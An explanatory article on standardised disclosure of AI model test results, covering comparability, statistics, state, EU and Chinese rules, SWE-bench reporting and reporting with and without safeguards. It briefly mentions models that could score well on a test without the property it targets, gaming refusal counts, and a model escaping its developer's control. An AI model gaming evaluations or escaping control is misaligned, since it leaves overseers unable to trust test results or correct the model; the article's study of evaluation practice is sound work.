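# Standardised disclosure of AI safety and capability results on a prescribed test scenario

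## What is a disclosure on a prescribed test scenario?

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before release, and the leading ones publish the results in a document usually called a system card or model card. The term *model report* covers both. A model report describes how the company trained the model, what the model can do, how it responds when a user asks for something harmful, and what safeguards it has. A disclosure is any statement, to the public or to a regulator, of what a developer's tests of a model found. Some laws now require certain disclosures.

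Each developer chooses its own tests, which makes the results hard to compare. NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that system cards can give little detail on how a company reached its results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Even reports from the same company may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets have changed.

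In a disclosure on a prescribed test scenario, every developer reports its model's result on the same test in the same form. Someone other than the developers, such as a regulator or a standards body, sets the tasks, the test conditions and the scoring rule. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that a duty to report safety results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, because outsiders could check their claims. That can only work if outsiders can tell whether a better result comes from a safer model or an easier test, and a prescribed test is one way to help them do so.

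Whether a prescribed scenario gives them that ability depends on comparability, gaming and summary. The first issue is whether a difference between two reported results reflects a difference between the models or between the ways the developers tested them. The second is whether a developer, or the model, can produce a good result without having the property that the test targets. The third is how much information remains when a developer reduces the result to a range, a midpoint or a grade.

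### Safety results and capability results

A safety result describes how a model behaves. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a "safe completion rate", the share of test conversations in which neither the model's answer nor its actions broke OpenAI's safety policies. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a "harmless response rate" of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, compared with 97.27% for its predecessor. OpenAI built its test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a lower rate for Astra would not mean that it is less safe than Claude Opus 4.1.

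Developers often also report the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Without this figure, a model that refused every request would look perfect. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* relays Anthropic's example of a model that scores well on a count of refusals by declining every question about suicide, but fails the person in crisis.

A capability result describes what a model can do, such as the share of programming tasks it completes. High scores help sell the product, but a high score on a dangerous capability brings restrictions. OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, so it classified the model as Critical under its own safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this level requires stronger safeguards during development and before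 release. The measures included encrypting the saved model, monitoring all its tool use, and pausing internal work that did not yet comply, according to the system card.

A capability that helps sell a model can be nearly the same as one that raises safety concerns. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, has a chapter of "Beneficial Capability Evaluations" in medicinal chemistry and genomics, and another of "Preparedness Evaluations" that includes troubleshooting in virology. A developer has a strong reason to get the best possible performance from its model on the beneficial evaluations, and less reason to do so on the preparedness ones. On tests of behaviour, it wants the model to look safe.

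Developers do not always follow these incentives. OpenAI announced the Critical rating itself. It later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave it credit for admitting this rather than dodging. But a reader cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks a dangerous capability or the developer did not try very hard to find it.

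### The parts of a test

An item is one question or task within a test, and a run is one complete pass of a model through all the items. Two runs of the same model rarely give the same score, because models choose their words partly at random. Scores can still vary when the randomness setting (the "temperature") is zero, because the way the provider batches requests can alter the output, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper on the statistics software *evalci* (2026) notes that the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

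The harness is the software around the model during a test. It consists of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the handling of its memory, and the limits on time and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, argues that the harness now determines what a score means.

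Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a model can give, for instance by rewording the instructions or letting the model reason for longer. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is by tuning the prompts on the same items they report. The International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests as a starting point that testers tune on 70–80% of the items and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

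Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the one they test may not be the one they release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, an early version that was stronger at AI research than the model it later released. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran dangerous-capability tests on the final checkpoint, a "helpful-only" checkpoint, and two partly trained ones, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

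Results can also depend on whether a model is tested with its safeguards, such as training that teaches it to refuse, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the large developers set up, separates tests made before safeguards are in place from tests made afterwards. The first are meant to find the upper limit of a dangerous capability, and the second to assess the risk that remains. Anthropic reported that without safeguards Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of its cyber tests, and that with safeguards it performed comparably. A developer with room for only one of these results could choose which to report.

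### Five elements that a rule can fix

A disclosure rule can separately standardise the facts reported, the test items, the run conditions, the summary figure, and who runs the test. The table shows the effect of each using an invented example, in which two developers, Aster and Birch, report how often their models comply with harmful requests, so a lower figure is better. Each row keeps the elements standardised in the rows above and adds one more.

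| Newly fixed | Aster reports | Birch reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Refuses 98% of harmful requests" | "Half as many harmful answers as our last model" |
| Facts reported | 2% of 500 blunt requests; filters on; one attempt each | 25% of 120 disguised requests; filters off; five attempts each |
| Test items | 5% of 200 requests | 30% of the same 200 |
| Run conditions | 22% | 30% |
| Summary figure | 35% | 30% |
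| Who runs the test | 34% | 33% |

With nothing fixed, the two statements concern different quantities. A reporting format lets readers see what each figure measures. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry, calls for the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. Proposed formats such as STREAM also specify what a report must contain but not which test to run. With this information, readers of Aster and Birch learn that the 2% and the 25% come from different requests under different conditions, so they can tell that the figures don't show which model is safer.

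Next, the rule requires both developers to use the same 200 requests. The gap is still wide, at 5% against 30%, but the filters alone might explain all of it, because Aster tested its model with its commercial product's filters and Birch tested its model without any.

A rule that fixes the run conditions specifies the checkpoint, the harness, the amount of elicitation, the state of the safeguards, the number of attempts and how each answer is scored. In the example, the rule adopts Birch's conditions, and Aster's figure rises to 22%. In a real case from September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published values on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. The International Network holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that whether to use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose, because a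 tester learns little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly.

Aster still looks better, and the reason is the summary figure. Each model made five attempts at each request. Aster reports the share of all attempts in which its model complied. Birch counts a request as a failure if its model complied *at least once* in the five. Neither choice is dishonest. An average describes the ordinary user, and a worst case describes an attacker who keeps trying; OpenAI uses the worst case in one of its tests of Astra, where the model succeeds only if it withholds unsafe help on every one of the attacker's attempts. Once the rule requires the worst case from both, Aster's figure rises to 35% and the order flips. (On the average, Birch would have reported 19%, so it had the better number all along.)

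The result can also depend on who runs the test. Birch tested its own model, running the whole test ten times and submitting the lowest result. When an outside institute runs the test once on each model, it finds 34% for Aster and 33% for Birch, and most of Birch's lead disappears. Outside organisations already test models on common terms. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how the start-up Gray Swan ran 17 of its own tests on many models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen.

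The rows of the table could come in another order. For example, a law could require an outside tester and fix nothing else. Two testers might then choose different items and different summaries, leaving the reader in much the same position as in the top rows of the table. An outside tester also doesn't control everything, including how much time it gets. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five business days with Astra and got four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

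### Standard error and confidence interval

Even with all five elements fixed, a score is an estimate. Take Birch's own submission. Its model complied on 60 of the 200 requests and stayed safe on 140, a score of 70%. Another 200 requests of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of such differences. For items that a model either passes or fails, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

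SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score and n the number of items. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. To halve it, a tester needs four times as many items.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above, in this case from 63.6% to 76.4%. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh items and built an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread the 95% as the chance that the true value lies inside this particular interval.

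The simple formula understates uncertainty on small tests. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model makes no mistakes, because the standard error is then zero and the interval has no width. This matters for safety results, many of which are close to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, which gives 63.3% to 75.9% for Birch's 140 out of 200. For a model that complied with none of the 200 requests, the Wilson interval for the compliance rate would run from 0% to about 1.9%.

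If many of the 200 requests are variants of a few templates, they carry less information than 200 independent ones, so the interval should be wider. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error. Intervals of this kind cover only chance variation from sampling, so they don't account for a different harness, a different checkpoint or a switched-off filter.

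A comparison between two models carries the uncertainty of both scores. The institute's one-point gap between Aster and Birch has a standard error of about 4.7 points if one treats the two scores as unrelated. Testing both models on the same requests reduces this error, because the models tend to fail on the same hard requests and a tester can compare their results request by request. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error falls to about 3.3 points, which is still far too large to rank the two models. At the same correlation, it would take more than 8,500 requests to distinguish a one-point gap from chance.

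## What do laws and agreements require developers to report?

Three American states, the European Union and China have rules on what developers must report about the safety of their models, but none prescribes the same test questions for every developer. The American and European rules list subjects to report on and let developers choose the tests. China's standard sets a minimum number of questions, a minimum sample and a pass rate, but each company writes its own questions.

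### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The act addresses catastrophic risk, which the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

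Under the act, every developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a new model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may put all this in a system card, so the act largely gives legal force to a document that the leading companies were already publishing.

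Each large developer sets these assessments for itself. It must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it checks whether a model has reached them. The act therefore specifies only the general topics to report, and the developer chooses the test items, run conditions, summary figure and tester. The act doesn't expressly require a number. As worded, it would allow one company to report that its model stayed below the company's own threshold for cyberattacks, while another published scores from a dozen tests.

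Readers may also lack the details they need to interpret a result, because developers are allowed to redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They also decide when a modified model differs enough from the original to need a new report.

The act sets no standard for the tests, even though the legislature declares in its opening findings that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". It encourages but does not require developers to match industry best practice in their disclosures. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers that the act covers.

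Amendments also reduced public disclosure. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that simplified the disclosure requirements, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the requirement to publish risk assessments of models in internal use. Large developers now send summaries of those assessments, every three months by default, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Developers can use a model internally for weeks before announcing it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks beforehand.

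SB 53 does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. This should deter developers from inventing results. It would do little about the gap between Aster's 2% and Birch's 25% in the earlier example, because both figures were true.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, repeats California's list of contents for the transparency report almost word for word. Its findings also call for "standardized" disclosures. The Act lets the developer decide the same four elements.

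But New York has created a regulator that might one day require results on a common test. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, in a form that the office prescribes, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". That phrase alone could cover test results, but the items the act goes on to list are the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, which suggests a register of companies. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, point out that the office can also make rules. It is unclear whether that authority would extend to requiring a common test, and nothing in the act's list suggests that the legislature had one in mind.

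Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the contents of the transparency report also match California's, and a system card again suffices.

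Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. The act also sets requirements for access and for the publication of audit results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit helps readers who doubt that a company did what it claims to have done, but it does not settle who runs the test, because a compliance auditor checks the developer's conduct and need not test the model. If Aster commits to an easy test in its framework and Birch commits to a hard one, both can pass the audit.

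### The EU's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office a "Safety and Security Model Report" before it puts such a model on the market. Unlike a system card, this report goes to the regulator, and the public may get only a summary.

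The code specifies what developers must report in more detail than the state laws do. The developer must describe the model, explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and document its tests and their results. Appendix 3 of the chapter requires the tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which means roughly that the result is not an accident of the set-up, holds outside the test, and could be obtained again by someone else. The appendix also requires thorough elicitation and, with some exceptions, evaluations by independent outsiders.

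So the code, unlike the state laws, sets requirements for the run conditions and the tester. But it sets a level of quality and leaves the design of the test open, so two developers can both comply using tests whose scores are not comparable. If a developer documents its test well enough for others to repeat it, the AI Office could in principle have that test run on a competitor's model. This would partly solve the problem, but the office would have to initiate it because the code does not require developers to run each other's tests.

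Outsiders have begun to propose formats for reports where the rules don't specify one. The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues proposes a single report on internal use that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. It lists indicators to report for each combination of risk factor and threat. The guide is voluntary, and it standardises the content of a report but doesn't provide a test.

### China's question banks and pass rates

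China's rules come closest to prescribing a test scenario. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) in 2024. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, this document sets the standard for the security assessment that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require. Companies carry out the assessment and submit a report on it when they file their service with the authorities. A national standard that builds on TC260-003, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect in November 2025. Both documents apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public.

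The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", from inciting subversion to promoting violence and obscenity, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the Chinese standards as reflecting the leadership's concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A pass therefore provides almost no information about catastrophic risk as California defines it. TC260-003 urged companies to watch for models that could deceive humans, copy themselves or help create biological weapons, but it included no test for this, and the 2025 text does not repeat the advice.

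To test a model, a company builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each, and checks the answers. Both versions give the same minimum figures:

| Question bank | Size of bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every listed risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
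| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The third bank prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. It must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as on subjects such as gender and health, so a company can't have its model avoid every sensitive topic. For the first bank, the company has people check one sample of at least 1,000 answers and also runs automated checks, such as keyword lists, on samples of the same size. The model has to score at least 90% on every sample. Companies should update the banks at least once a month.

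These figures are less binding than the table suggests. TC260-003 requires the sample sizes and pass rates but only recommends the bank size, and recommendations do not count towards the overall result. The 2025 standard keeps only the 90% rate in its main text and moves the bank sizes, the samples and the two refusal rates to an appendix headed "for Reference". The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) also lists the whole standard as recommended. A company that wants a smooth filing may well keep to the figures anyway, but CSET considers it unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the guidelines as they rush to develop new models.

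The larger problem for comparing results is that each company writes its own questions. It needs at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14, for a total of 1,130. It can spread the remaining 870 as it likes, and it decides how hard each question is. It also writes the procedure for judging whether an answer contains one of the risks. Two companies can therefore both report 92% after testing their models on different questions under different marking rules.

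Both texts fix one run condition by defining "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any further processing. A company therefore can't reach 90% by running a bad model behind a good output filter, which is how Aster kept its figure down in the earlier example. Other conditions remain open, including the instructions given to the model, the randomness setting and the number of attempts at each question.

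The standard also fixes the summary figure, and is stricter about it than any of the Western rules. The Standardization Administration of China defines the "qualified rate" as the share of sampled answers that contain none of the 31 risks, and sets the minimum at 90%. The standard does not require a confidence interval. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points by the formula given earlier, so a model with a true rate of 89% would reach 90% on a single sample about one time in six. Under TC260's earlier rules, the company then records whether it "conforms" to each provision, and concludes that it meets the requirements fully, partially or not at all.

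The company may run the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it runs the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. The results go to the authorities. Companies must separately tell the public about the service's suitable users and uses, its limitations, a summary of the models behind it, and the personal data it collects, but test scores are not on this list in either version.

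A regulator could still get comparable results under this system. The 2025 standard is also meant as a reference for government departments and outside evaluators, and any of them could test many models on the same question bank, though the standard does not require it.

### Voluntary agreements and a federal bill

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models) have joined the accord that the White House announced in September 2026. They met officials on 3 December to agree on dates. According to the White House's statement, as reported by CNA (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. By then, the companies are also to announce a process for internal controls that monitor their models' alignment, so that the models do not get into digital or technical systems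 in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

These milestones cover how a company supervises itself. They do not require a common test or the publication of results, and because the minimum standards are internal, each company could write its own. The external auditor is the only outsider involved. As in Illinois, an auditor can hold a company to its promises, but those promises may still differ between companies.

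The Paris call for AI safety and security, from November 2026, is vaguer about dates but could do more to make results comparable. According to the Canadian news site BetaKit, the signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of frontier models, and to develop and follow common technical standards. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing. The standards have yet to be written, but if they include a shared test, they would provide what the state laws lack. Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have signed. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not, so a standard agreed under the call would miss several of the largest developers. BetaKit adds that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

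In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would change who looks at the model. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, describes it as a bipartisan proposal in the House that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators in their development process. OpenAI was backing it in mid-September 2026, when it was still a proposal. Nothing in this description amounts to a prescribed test, and evaluators at two companies could still use different methods. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluation needs other measures alongside it, and measurement standards were one of those she named. (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have separately discussed an industry body that would test models before release.)

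### The instruments side by side

The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act, which is not law. "Open" means that the developer decides.

| Instrument | Facts reported | Test items | Run conditions | Summary figure | Who runs the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | List of subjects | Open | Open | Open | Open, but the developer must disclose outside involvement |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same list, plus a company statement in the regulator's form | Open | Open | Open | As in California |
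| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same list | Open | Open | Open | Open; an outsider audits compliance from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Detailed contents | Open | Quality criteria only | Open | Developer, and in many cases outsiders as well |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 and TC260-003 | Assessment report under TC260-003, for the authorities | Topics and minimum numbers; company writes the questions | Output before filtering; the rest open | Pass rates | Company or a third party |
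| White House accord (December milestones) | No results required | Open | Open | Open | Open; an external auditor monitors safety |
| Paris call | Capabilities, limitations and risks | Common standards promised | Common standards promised | Common standards promised | Some independent testing |

The three state laws prescribe the subjects developers must report on, but not a common test. The EU code goes slightly further by setting criteria for how developers test. China's standard fixes the number of questions, the state of the output filters and the pass rates, but each company chooses its own questions, so a fixed pass rate means little. A Chinese regulator can learn from the filings that every model scored at least 90%, but not which of two models is safer.

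## How comparable are published results now, and what does a common format add?

No law yet requires developers to run the same test items, so two model reports share a test only if both developers chose it. Many chose SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, the model receives an existing program and a report of a problem with it, and must write a change that fixes the problem. Automatic checks determine whether it has succeeded, as Brand and Denain of the research organisation Epoch AI explain. According to the SWE-bench website, human reviewers checked every task to make sure it was clearly described and solvable.

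Developers use SWE-bench Verified scores both to sell a product and to judge its risk. Anthropic cited one when it called Claude Opus 4 the best coding model in the world. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the test as part of the company's safety framework, in which the ability to complete software engineering tasks alone was a key component of a "Medium" rating for autonomy. OpenAI later retired the test because of its flaws. Its history is still useful because developers used the same items and scoring rule but each decided everything else.

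### SWE-bench Verified in successive model reports

Developers did not all use the same number of tasks, and the other settings changed from one release to the next.

| Model | Tasks | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 477 | Average of 4 runs |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor and planning tool |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 500 | Command line and file editor; extended reasoning off |
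| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool and a tool for submitting the answer; average of 10 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude Opus 4; average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on; average of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | Reasoning at maximum effort; average of 5 runs |

Developers left out tasks that did not run reliably on their own computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which reports the organisation's own tests of many models, gives typical reasons: some checks need internet access, and some old programs no longer work with the software they depend on. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks and uses 484. This is defensible because failing a broken task reveals nothing about the model, and Epoch AI expects the effect on scores to be negligible.

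The effect could be larger than that. Suppose a model solves 358 of OpenAI's 477 tasks, which is 75%. Its score on all 500 would be 71.6% if it failed the 23 missing tasks and 76.2% if it solved them. The true figure probably lies well inside those limits, but the missing tasks could still change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are a point apart.

The number of runs probably matters least of the differences in the table, even though it looks like the largest. Averaging 25 runs instead of 4 cuts the random error in the average score by a factor of 2.5, but it doesn't change the expected score. Tools and reasoning settings can raise or lower the expected score. When Anthropic described its harness for an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it noted that start-ups and open-source developers had greatly improved results from the same model by optimising the software around it.

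Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* shows how much the test method can affect a score. It reports standard scores and "high compute" scores, for which the model attempted each task several times in parallel. Anthropic discarded any attempt that broke the program's existing checks and had another model pick the best of the rest. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% under the standard method and 79.4% with high compute, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%. The change of method added about seven points to each model's score, far more than the 0.2 points between the two models under the standard method.

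Anthropic disclosed all of this in an appendix. It stated which tools it had used and that it had dropped the planning tool, and it warned that the OpenAI scores in its comparison came from 477 tasks. The appendix also covers TAU-bench, a test in which the model follows the rules of an airline or a shop. Anthropic had raised the step limit from 30 to 100, but most attempts finished within 30 steps and only one went past 50, so a reader can see that the higher limit made little difference. Anthropic had also added a prompt that encouraged the model to write down its thoughts, but the appendix doesn't give the score without it, so a reader can't tell how much the prompt affected the result.

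### An audit of about 102,000 results

Most published results come with much less information than Anthropic's appendix. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined several public collections of test results into one database and checked what information accompanied each result. The database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. It includes results from developers and from outsiders such as leaderboards.

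Reuel and colleagues had to establish what each score referred to. A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", for example, referred to its accuracy on the advanced problems in a 500-question version of that test, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. They therefore counted combinations of a model, a benchmark and a precisely specified metric. Of 50,461 such combinations, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one basic fact needed to repeat the test. The limit on answer length was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. For tests in which a model works through a task with tools, the database never contained the plan of the test or the limits on the model's work.

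Developers may have published the missing facts in some of those 96.5% of cases. The database draws on leaderboards, testing software and contributions from volunteers, so it may lack a setting that a developer published in an appendix. However, the basic facts are a minimal standard that leaves out the hardware and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so even a result that meets it may be hard to reproduce exactly.

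The same caution applies to comparing developers' entries with outsiders' entries for the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark where the database had results from both. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic facts on average, and the developers' entries contained none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. But the collection that supplies much of this documentation had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, which must pull the median down.

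Readers can seldom check one reported result against another. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. That party often seems to have been an outsider, since reports from the developer alone made up 15.1% for tests of models that act with tools, 12.5% for general tests and 0.8% for safety tests. The safety figure is encouraging, but only for tests that outsiders can run, because only the developer can report results from its private tests.

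Organisations that reported the same measure often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations used the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. They also give a much lower figure for disagreement between parties, 7.2%, but this is a share of all the pairs of model and benchmark that more than one party reported, of which there were about 900. Parties reporting on the same pair may use different metrics or different parts of the test, and then there is presumably no disagreement to count. The 51.9% figure is therefore more relevant to whether two organisations get the same answer when they measure the same thing, though it rests on fewer than 200 cases.

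Some of those disagreements may be due to chance, because the threshold ignores sampling variation. On a test with 30 items, two runs that differ on two items are 6.7 points apart, which exceeds the threshold. A four-point gap on a test with 5,000 items would not count as a disagreement, even though it could hardly be chance. The audit therefore can't show what share of the gaps came from how organisations ran the tests. It does show that a reader who picks one published score for a model could easily have found a noticeably different one elsewhere.

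### Results before and after safeguards

For safety results, whether the model's safeguards were on can matter more than any of these settings. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. If a developer publishes only a good result with safeguards, readers can't tell whether the model is harmless in itself or would become dangerous if an attacker got around the safeguards or stole the model.

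Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI looked at models from 2024 and early 2025 and found that most companies reported results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. OpenAI gave both for its model o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for its R1 model. Reassuring statements from Google and Anthropic were therefore not directly comparable. Practice has improved in some places since then, as Anthropic's two sets of cyber results for Claude Opus 4.8 show.

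Bowen and colleagues demonstrated the point on four models. They first asked each model weapons-related chemistry questions innocuous enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
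| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if judged only on knowledge. They differ on compliance, but there o1 looks much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew far less and would presumably be less useful to an attacker who got past its refusals. Readers therefore need both columns to tell the three models apart. Bowen and colleagues had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used innocuous questions in place of a proper test, and they call their cut-offs for "high" capability and compliance arbitrary. But the argument depends only on the fact that models can rank differently on the two measures.

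### The STREAM standard

Several groups have proposed formats that would make developers state such settings. The most detailed, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria in six groups, written after consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

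| Group | Criteria | What the model report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and the threat in question; scores that would rule the capability in or out; a sample item and answer |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of items; origin of the answer key; details of the human or automatic graders |
| Elicitation | 3 | Exact version of the model; active safeguards; prompts, tools and limits |
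| Performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores on the test, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | Overall conclusion; evidence that would have changed it; expected near-term progress; time for review before release; disagreements |

A developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of each criterion and a whole point for meeting the fuller version. For elicitation, the minimum is a list of the methods, including the tools and how the developer prompted the model. Full credit also requires details such as the temperature and the limits on time and tokens, which Reuel and colleagues usually found missing. To earn full credit, a developer that tested only an earlier checkpoint must also estimate how far that checkpoint's abilities differ from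 those of the released model.

The criteria on safeguards overlap with the proposal from FAR.AI. McCaslin and colleagues add that a model without safeguards may not show the upper limit of its abilities, since o1 scored better with safeguards than without on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests. They suggest that the extra training that stops a model from refusing may also make it less capable. A report of both results is therefore most useful when it also explains how the developer produced the version without safeguards.

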